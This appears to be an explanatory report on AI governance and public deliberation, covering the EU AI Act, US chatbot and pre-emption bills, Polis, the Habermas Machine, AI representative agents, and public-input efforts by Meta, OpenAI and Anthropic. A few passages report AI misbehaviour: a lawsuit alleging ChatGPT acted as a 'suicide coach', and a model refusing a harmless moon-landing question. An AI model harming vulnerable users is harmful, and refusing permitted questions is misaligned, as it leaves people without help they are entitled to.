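The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. They depend on technical standards, because a company that follows an official standard can presume it complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not publish the first standard, which covers quality management, until October 2026.

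The EU therefore amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It also added some prohibitions, which apply from December 2026. The regulation is dated 8 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk uses were originally due to start.

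The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and that lawmakers missed a chance to fix this in the Omnibus. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only gave itself more time. The delay was probably better than enforcing rules without the standards that explain them, but it also means nobody will know before 2028 how well the high-risk rules work.

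Colorado went further and replaced the broad AI act it had passed in 2024, which xAI and the US Justice Department had challenged in court. The governor signed the replacement, based mainly on giving people notice, in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

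Collingridge wanted early decisions to be easy to correct, and both laws were. But neither government corrected its law on the basis of experience, because companies had not yet had to follow the rules. Those who found the rules burdensome also had good reason to press for changes before the rules took effect.

### Who writes the chatbot bills

Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. California passed one of the first such laws, SB 243, in 2025. The version that passed the state Senate by 28 votes to 4 would have stopped chatbots from manipulating users' engagement, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. It would also have made companies disclose that their chatbots are not human and report on users' suicidal thoughts. The final law kept the disclosure rule and a form of reporting, but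 dropped the original rule against reward schemes that encourage heavy use, which was the part closest to the complaint about social media.

Much of the argument is about the wording that determines when companies have duties toward minors. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares very similar bills in six states. Hawaii's bill would require some disclosures only if the company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Arizona's would apply the corresponding duties only to minors who hold an account. Some safety advocates call this a loophole, since a company could suspect that a user is 14 and do nothing until the user says so. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objects to the wording, but for different reasons.

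The advocates' objection is well founded. Many Australian children who kept their social media accounts had listed a false age, and a rule that relied on what children say about themselves would miss them.

Companies and campaigners both supply legislators with proposals. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* asks Congress to require notices that chatbots are not sentient, ban game-like rewards for minors, and set rules for conversations about self-harm. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* is a model state law that would treat chatbots as products, making companies liable for a harmful chatbot much as they are for a faulty airbag. Google's plan would give companies a list of duties, while EPIC's would let them be sued over harms that nobody had listed. That is an advantage if the harms of a new technology are as hard to foresee as Collingridge thought, though companies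 would find it harder to know in advance whether they had complied.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

The US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but by November Republicans were again trying to pre-empt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws.

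In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that by late November Congress had still not passed a law to settle the matter.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a compromise. Their first draft, in June, combined transparency rules for frontier AI with a three-year limit on state regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* cites criticism that this would replace "a state floor" with "a federal ceiling".

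The narrower FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July and went to committee, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but leave states free to protect minors and enforce general laws. In November Trahan proposed a change that would let states pass stricter rules.

Democrats won the House in November and take control in January. Any bill must also survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation, as Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Child safety may be the easiest subject to agree on. A bill by Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Brian Schatz would make AI companies offer family accounts that parents can control, according to Axios' *Congress ramps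 up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Even that bill may face a First Amendment challenge.

The history of social media gives two reasons to be wary of broad pre-emption. First, Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws and has no end date, so one early decision bound every state for decades. A three-year limit would at least force Congress to reconsider. Second, state attorneys general did more than Congress to change Instagram. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Danny Weiss of the campaign group Common Sense Media calls passing a weak federal law and then pre-empting the states a "nonstarter".

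Companies have a fair complaint about fifty different sets of rules, particularly small companies that cannot afford lawyers in every state. Their complaint is a better argument for common definitions and reporting forms than for preventing states from acting when Congress does not.

### What acting earlier achieved

The early laws have mostly produced information. Large developers in California must publish their safety plans, and makers of general-purpose models have had duties in Europe since August 2025. A well-informed government could have demanded roughly the same of Facebook in 2010. But companies still choose many of their own tests, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a staggered release, which would give researchers a comparison group.

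It is much harder to say whether the laws have prevented any harm. Some of the most visible changes followed lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after a family alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" for their son. Semafor suggests that companies may also tighten their own rules to avoid federal legislation. If so, a bill can have some effect without passing, but companies can later reverse voluntary changes, as the platforms did with access for researchers.

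The fourth premise, that AI is still new enough for rules to shape it, therefore holds for only some decisions. Governments can still decide how companies test future models, who may audit them, and whether chatbots carry advertisements. But companies released chatbots before any of these laws applied, so governments can no longer decide whether the public should have them at all.

An early law also does not mean that the public has deliberated. Elected legislators passed these laws, so the laws have more democratic authority than the terms Meta negotiated with the states. But none of the laws in the table came out of a lay inquiry like the Cambridge review board's. In Hawaii, industry groups and safety advocates argued over the phrase "actual knowledge", while most parents probably never heard of it. Sanders and Schneier wanted a broad public discussion of which rules to adopt, and complained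 in 2024 that it was not happening, particularly in the United States. Legislators there have since passed several laws without such a discussion.

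## Software for deliberation among large numbers of people, 2012 to 2026

The formats described so far are poorly suited to a broad public discussion of AI. Citizens' assemblies are small, and the feedback forms in Britain's GM debate gave people no way to respond to each other's views. Since 2012 programmers have tried to overcome these limits with software that lets thousands of people react to each other's opinions. Several consultations on AI have used such software, including one in 2023 in which Anthropic asked Americans to help write principles for a chatbot.

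### How Polis finds agreement

The best-known program is Polis, whose method Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in detail in *Polis*. An organiser asks an open question, and participants answer with short statements in their own words. Other participants see the statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so people who object have to write their own for others to vote on.

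Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.

With 100 statements, each person's opinions are a list of 100 numbers. Polis reduces these to two with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It finds the combination of statements that best separates the voters, then the combination that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. A person's two scores give their position on a map, where people who vote alike are usually close together. People who voted rarely would end up near the middle, because most of their numbers are averages filled in for missing votes, so the software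 moves them outwards. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, it doubles the distance from the centre (√(100/25) = 2).

The software then sorts the people on the map into clusters called opinion groups. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that best separates the people.

Finally, Polis scores each statement by how widely the groups share it, a measure that *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls group-informed consensus. For each group, it estimates the chance P that a member agrees:

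P = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The consensus score is the product of P across all the groups. The extra 1 and 2 stop a statement from getting an extreme score on very few votes. With no votes, P is one half, and a single agree vote raises it only to two thirds.

In an invented example, 100 people vote on two statements about Uber, and the software has put 80 of them in one group and 20 in another.

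| | "Ban Uber" | "Make drivers buy insurance" |
|---|---|---|
| Large group, agree votes | 76 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Large group, P | 77/82 = 0.94 | 57/82 = 0.70 |
| Small group, agree votes | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Small group, P | 5/22 = 0.23 | 15/22 = 0.68 |
| Overall support | 80% | 70% |
| **Consensus score** | **0.21** | **0.47** |

The ban has more support overall, but insurance scores more than twice as high, because multiplying lowers the score of any statement that even one group rejects. The size of a group hardly affects the score. If another 80 people joined and voted exactly like the large group, overall support for the ban would rise to 87%, but its score would still be 0.21.

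This gives some protection against the uneven turnout that distorted the GM forms. It does not help people whose whole group stayed away, and it gives a small group something close to a veto, but only if the software happens to classify it as a separate group.

The scoring rule is therefore a political choice. vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the page for a Polis conversation about Uber, told participants that the system looked for opinions shared across different groups rather than counting how many people held each one. The version now online also applies other rules to the same votes, some favouring popularity and others representation or diversity.

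### Uber in Taiwan

The conversation about Uber was the first large test of Polis in national policy. In 2014, Taiwanese students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade deal with China. Afterwards, the government asked for their help in consulting the public, and g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, built a process called vTaiwan that combined Polis with face-to-face meetings. Its first subject, in the summer of 2015, was how to regulate Uber.

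Close to 2,000 people took part. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook, so the participants were not a random sample. About 100 people wrote nearly 200 statements, of which 98 remained after moderation, and 1,238 participants voted often enough to be counted. The software found one group in favour of Uber and one against. The group against was about twice as large, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), so a simple majority vote would probably have gone against the company.

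Participants instead began writing statements that both sides could accept, and almost everyone agreed with seven of them. These included calls for "a fair regulatory regime" and for letting drivers work for several fleets at once. Small and colleagues found that wording mattered a great deal. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxis could improve.

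Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that the points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting on 27 August 2015. Audrey Tang, an activist who later became Taiwan's digital minister, recorded the consensus that private cars booked through an app should be legal and need not be yellow, but that only yellow taxis should pick people up on the street.

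The government took four years to settle the rules. In October 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers had to book in advance, with fares no lower than an ordinary taxi's. It also said it would keep penalising unlicensed Uber cars (Taipei Times, 2016). That December the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, or about $780,000 (Fortune, *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan*, 2016). In 2017 Uber and the authorities reached a truce under which Uber supplied its technology to car-rental companies.

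In June 2019 the ministry ended the truce by requiring rental cars to charge by the hour or day. *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019), published by the business group AmCham Taiwan, attributes the change to pressure from taxi companies before the 2020 election. Uber gave in that October and agreed to work with the new class of taxi, as it announced in *A Path Forward* (2019). From 1 December, the ministry was to fine drivers who broke the rental rule, according to the Taipei Times (2019).

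Two parts of the 2015 consensus survived: the cars need not be yellow, and they cannot pick people up on the street. But drivers had to pass a test for a commercial licence and, at least in 2019, charge metered fares, so the private cars that participants had wanted to legalise in effect had to become taxis. MIT Technology Review credited vTaiwan with bringing the two camps together, but the dispute reopened within months of its article. Everyone had agreed that regulation should be fair, and the ministry tightened the rules in 2019 because it thought Uber was competing unfairly with taxis.

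vTaiwan also had a weak mandate. By August 2018 it had handled 26 cases and claimed that 80% had led to decisive government action, but the government had no duty to act on any of them. In 2016 about 450 people took a few weeks to work out rules for selling alcohol online, which officials had failed to do in four years. A new administration then withdrew the resulting bill along with everything else awaiting a vote. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Participation fell during the pandemic, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which also mentions the heavy demands on volunteers. Join, a petition site that the government runs itself, has a slightly stronger mandate. An agency that agrees to take part must give a point-by-point response to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures.

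### Agreement without reasons

In *Computing consensus* (2026), the linguistic anthropologist Janet Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". People who deliberate reach agreement by giving each other reasons, whereas Polis looks for patterns in participants' votes. Connor describes a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial because its members could see no connection between the statements that Polis had labelled as consensus.

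The Uber case supports this objection, because people could vote for fair regulation while meaning opposite things by it. The map's two dimensions also captured only about 28% of the variation in the votes, so two people side by side on it could still disagree about a great deal.

Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, replies that most people on social media read and never write, and that voting lets them take part with very little effort. Some supporters accept that Polis can only supplement discussion. vTaiwan used it this way in 2015, to find out what a meeting should discuss. Connor's objection is much weaker there because people at the meeting could give the reasons. The objection applies fully when an organiser presents the votes as the considered judgment of the public.

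### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a program that uses people's reasons as well as their votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) called it the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they reason together under ideal conditions.

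Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, then drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the program counted the predicted rankings like ballots, using a rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

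Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The program used the criticisms to write new drafts, which the members also ranked. They then chose between the winners of the two rounds. Each question took about 15 minutes.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, most of whom came from an online research platform and were not a representative sample. In the comparison with human mediators, one randomly chosen member in each of 75 six-person groups wrote statements for the rest. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

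The AI's lead over the human mediators was modest. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105. Length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed the AI's statements more after the researchers adjusted for it. Outside judges thought the AI's statements were clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

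There is better evidence that the criticisms helped. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People may simply prefer what they have put more work into, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which a version of the program wrote some of the new drafts without receiving the criticisms. Groups ranked those drafts below the ones that used the criticisms.

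Groups were also less divided after using the program, but not after exchanging opinions without it. The researchers replicated these results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. Some organisers might want this, and they could adjust the counting rule to strengthen or weaken the effect. Errors in the predicted rankings would be harder to correct, and according to the essay they would probably be worse for people who write in non-standard English.

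Participants using the Habermas Machine wrote to the program and did not talk to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, responds that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. The machine's standard procedure also had no stage for questioning experts, unlike the Cambridge review board's. The program is good at drafting a text that a small group can accept, but a group that knows little about a technology could use it to agree on a bad policy.

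### Who writes the agreement

In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should help people deliberate and leave the conclusions to them. They want AI to protect people's autonomy, encourage respect, give everyone an equal voice and support active citizenship without replacing it. They accept AI that finds agreement among statements people have written, but think AI that writes the agreement itself may replace deliberation. By this standard Polis is acceptable and the Habermas Machine is doubtful, although elsewhere they cite the Habermas Machine as a way to identify agreement.

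The paper's case for using AI is mainly about cost. Assemblies need trained facilitators, and someone has to read everything people submit. Software can translate and summarise thousands of contributions, with little extra cost for each additional person. In one experiment the paper cites, an AI suggested more considerate wording to people arguing about politics, which improved their conversations without changing their views on policy.

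Summaries are the weak point. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the contributions. An organiser could therefore steer a consultation without altering any comments. This is already a practical concern because vTaiwan's volunteers now use generative AI to summarise opinions, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

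Human organisers can steer a consultation too, and moderators kept only about half the statements in the Uber conversation. But if the organisers publish the deleted statements, anyone can judge whether the moderators were right to remove them. Outsiders cannot easily tell why a language model left something out. The best safeguard so far is to let participants correct the summary, as the Habermas Machine does. The developers of Polis have experimented with a similar check by having Anthropic's model Claude turn its summaries into new statements that participants could vote on.

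But participants may not notice every problem. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, even though both were equally biased. How much participants like a tool is therefore poor evidence of how well it helps them deliberate.

### AI agents as representatives

Polis and the Habermas Machine need people to contribute to every discussion. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a system in which an AI agent interviews someone and then argues on that person's behalf with other agents (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). A separate AI drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

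Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago began with simulated people, whose life stories an AI had written to reflect the American population. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern large teams of AI agents, the representatives agreed at the earliest possible point. Either the written policies were too vague to object to or the simulated people were too agreeable.

The researchers then made disagreement unavoidable by asking the agents to divide a budget among four priorities. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted, scored as 100 minus half the total difference. If someone wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

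Across 5,947 of these discussions, simulated people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less than the rest. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference.

The researchers next recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each person tried three processes in random order.

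| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, after which an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, after which one AI wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure matches the results of a questionnaire that people completed after each process, but the agents closed about 58% of the gap when people compared the three processes directly, and only about 40% in ratings during the discussions.

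A more serious limitation is that no participant deliberated with another human. Even in the direct discussion, the other four members were AI agents playing invented people. The study therefore shows how people feel about having an AI represent them, but it cannot show whether a group of agents would reach the same decision as the people they represent.

Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that leading models reflect a fairly narrow range of values, and that agents assigned political positions drift towards the model's own views during a debate. Giving everyone an agent from the same family of models would make influence more equal, since differences in influence were smaller among five versions of Google's Gemini. But the agents might then all drift in the same direction.

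Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and in an earlier study such agents predicted people's policy choices better than political orientation did. These findings suggest that agents can represent the opinions people already hold, but deliberation is supposed to change some of those opinions, and an agent has to guess how. The people it represents can still learn something afterwards. On average, participants changed their own preferred budgets by 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, not much less than the 15.4 points when they spoke for themselves.

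Once people learned that agents instructed to be stubborn and talkative did better, everyone would have a reason to send one, and those who didn't would lose influence. About 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not tested such limits.

They recommend using agents to amplify what people say, without replacing their participation, and see the most promise in discussions that people could not otherwise join because the subject is too technical or the information is confidential. This is reasonable for technical subjects, at least as a way to collect more views before an assembly meets. Confidential subjects are harder, because people who can't see the information can't check whether their agents used it well.

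Researchers could learn much more by having the same people both deliberate together and send agents, then comparing the two decisions. Participants in the 2026 study were evenly split on whether they would rather have an agent or talk to other people, but the study had only let them try an agent.

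## Public input run by AI companies, 2022 to 2026

AI companies have tried some of these methods on their own products. Since 2022 Meta has sponsored online discussions among samples of the public, and OpenAI has asked people to rank a chatbot's answers. Anthropic has collected rules for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans and had its model Claude interview tens of thousands of users.

| When | Company | Participants | Main question |
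|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Meta | 6,488 in 32 countries | How far should companies police bullying in virtual reality? |
| 2023 | Anthropic | 1,002 in the United States | What rules should a chatbot follow? |
| October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | What principles should guide how generative AI deals with users? |
| October 2024 | Meta | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How should AI agents and users interact? |
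| 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Which of four answers from a chatbot is best? |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | 80,508 in 159 countries | What do you want from AI, and what worries you? |

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) described its community forums as "a new method for making decisions". According to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), the company had already run a pilot on climate misinformation. The first full forum, in December 2022, dealt with bullying and harassment in virtual reality.

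The forums use deliberative polling, a method that James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give them briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. The results show participants' final opinions and how much those opinions changed. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants do not write recommendations.

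*Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* describes the 2022 forum. Fourteen polling organisations recruited social media users, and the main gap in coverage was China. The participants spent a weekend talking in 23 languages. Software moderated the small-group video discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing and intervening when someone was rude. Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.

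The agenda listed 56 proposals, each with arguments for and against. The hardest ones concerned "members-only" spaces, where people choose to meet and may want privacy.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give the platform's owner access to video from the space | 59% | 71% |
| *Where bullying or harassment is repeated:* | | |
| Warn users as they enter | 76% | 85% |
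| Make the creators take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Take action against the creators | 57% | 67% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Stop the creators earning money from the space | 49% | 54% |
| Stop the creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Stop the creators making more such spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

The larger shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, since the usual margin of error for 6,300 people is about 1.2 percentage points. But individual opinions moved less than the percentages suggest. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for video access rose from 6.8 to 7.3, so many of the people who changed sides had probably been near the middle.

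A control group of similar size also answered both surveys, without deliberating. Comparing the two groups would show how much of each shift came from deliberation, but Stanford's announcement gives the changes only for the people who deliberated.

The lab describes the participants' advice as "not punitive", since fewer than half supported removing a space, or stopping its creators from making more spaces or inviting more people. But support for all the penalties in the table rose, and 54% supported cutting off a creator's income. Weighing the arguments may have made participants stricter, or a weekend spent discussing bullying may have made it seem more urgent. They also became better informed, scoring about ten percentage points higher on nine factual questions.

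At the end, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. It is hard to tell whether the company did. Meta had chosen the subject so that the forum could advise on products such as Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality platform. It now calls the forum "an important pilot to establish proof of concept", and doesn't name any rule that changed as a result on its page about the event.

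The two forums on generative AI used the same method with far fewer people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* reports opinion in each of the four countries in the 2023 forum. If the samples were equal, each country had about 390 people and a margin of error of about five percentage points. For the five countries in the 2024 forum, the margin would be about seven points. Samples of this size are large enough to identify a large majority in one country, but not to detect small differences between countries.

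The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began inside the British government, designed and ran the 2023 forum. BIT concluded that such forums are feasible and produce "concrete and actionable recommendations". BIT was assessing its own work for a client, and its conclusion does not establish whether anyone acted on the recommendations.

Meta's forums avoided the main fault of Facebook's user votes, their dependence on turnout, by recruiting a sample of participants. But the forums were only advisory, while the votes could in theory have bound the company.

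### OpenAI and the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 with Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that funded ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for consulting the public about AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

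OpenAI continued to seek public input on a small scale. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people influenced some of the changes described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's update to its public document on how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company published a fuller exercise it called collective alignment.

According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot that OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking, but they did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec.

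People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would score 50% if the figure counts pairs of answers, as seems likely. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, so the agreement may be partly due to that training rather than the Spec.

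OpenAI tried turning the disagreements into proposals with an automated method and by having a researcher read the responses. The automated method missed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed this. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy and product plans.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, provided that it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text clarifies that this covers content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a named politician or party.

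OpenAI held back two proposals that were more consequential. Many participants wanted the chatbot to produce more tailored political content, but the company refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this, but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

The refusal on political content was reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the method, which had participants judge each answer on its own. One message tailored to one voter looks harmless, and the danger appears only when a campaign sends millions of them. The students in the TikTok study likewise gave very different answers about quitting alone and quitting together. A panel that had heard evidence about political targeting might have sided with OpenAI or proposed a limit that nobody at the company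 had thought of. OpenAI says that bigger changes need more deliberation and more expert advice.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing what it turned down and why, but it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

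In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published more of the data from the same participants. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal* that participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 for "avoid this" to 10, and could add their own. The dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context.

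The researchers then tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences. They scored new answers against the criteria and had 982 people rank those answers. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. So a company can predict a group's average preference fairly well and still disappoint many of its members. Hitzig and colleagues suggest using the data to study such disagreements, and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

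OpenAI's staff still write the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public feedback is one source of changes, along with problems that staff find, new products and new safety policies.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic let the public write a whole set of rules, but only for an experimental model. It trains Claude partly by a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, or constitution. A grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices. Anthropic's employees had written the list in use in 2023. To see what would happen if other people wrote it, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with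 public input on AI.

The 1,002 participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but the recruiting company could not balance the sample by race. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in a pilot without this filter had been confused. This excluded the many Americans who were paying little attention to AI.

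Participants used Polis, the program that Taiwan had used for its consultation on Uber. They voted on short statements and, after at least 30 votes, could add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* puts the totals at 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the organisers turned these into a constitution:

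1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.
2. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups and gave each statement a consensus score, the chance of agreement in one group multiplied by the chance in the other.
3. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
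4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. If both groups agreed equally, a statement would need about 85% support in each to reach that score (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The cutoff resulted from the researchers wanting a text of familiar length, because they were unsure how the training would work with a longer one. They did not choose 0.723 as the right level of agreement.

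The public text had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half the concepts overlapped. The public text put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The consensus requirement excluded statements on which the two groups disagreed. One was that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The constitution therefore covers what nearly everyone accepted and contains little on the questions that divide Americans. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

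The researchers trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seeds. Human raters compared the models' responses, and the researchers used their choices to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
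| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The two models were about equally capable and helpful. Anthropic's 2023 post reported no significant difference in harmlessness either, though Huang and colleagues later called the difference "only just statistically significant". The 22-point gap is small and means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time.

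The public model was less biased than the other model in all nine categories of a social bias test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Some of the largest improvements were on disability and physical appearance. The public model was also more likely to answer factual questions that sound controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

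Landemore takes the bias results as evidence that public input can make a model better. The results show that these principles helped, at least on one test. Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles, but they had not emphasized disability as much, and finding such gaps is a good reason to ask other people. The evidence is still thin, because Anthropic called the difference small and had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. The researchers also think they should not have used the same training prompts for both models, because some of the public's principles were barely relevant to those prompts.

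The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### Interviews with Claude users

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to an interview. A version of Claude asked a fixed set of questions and followed up on the answers. Over one week, 80,508 people took part. The results date from March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

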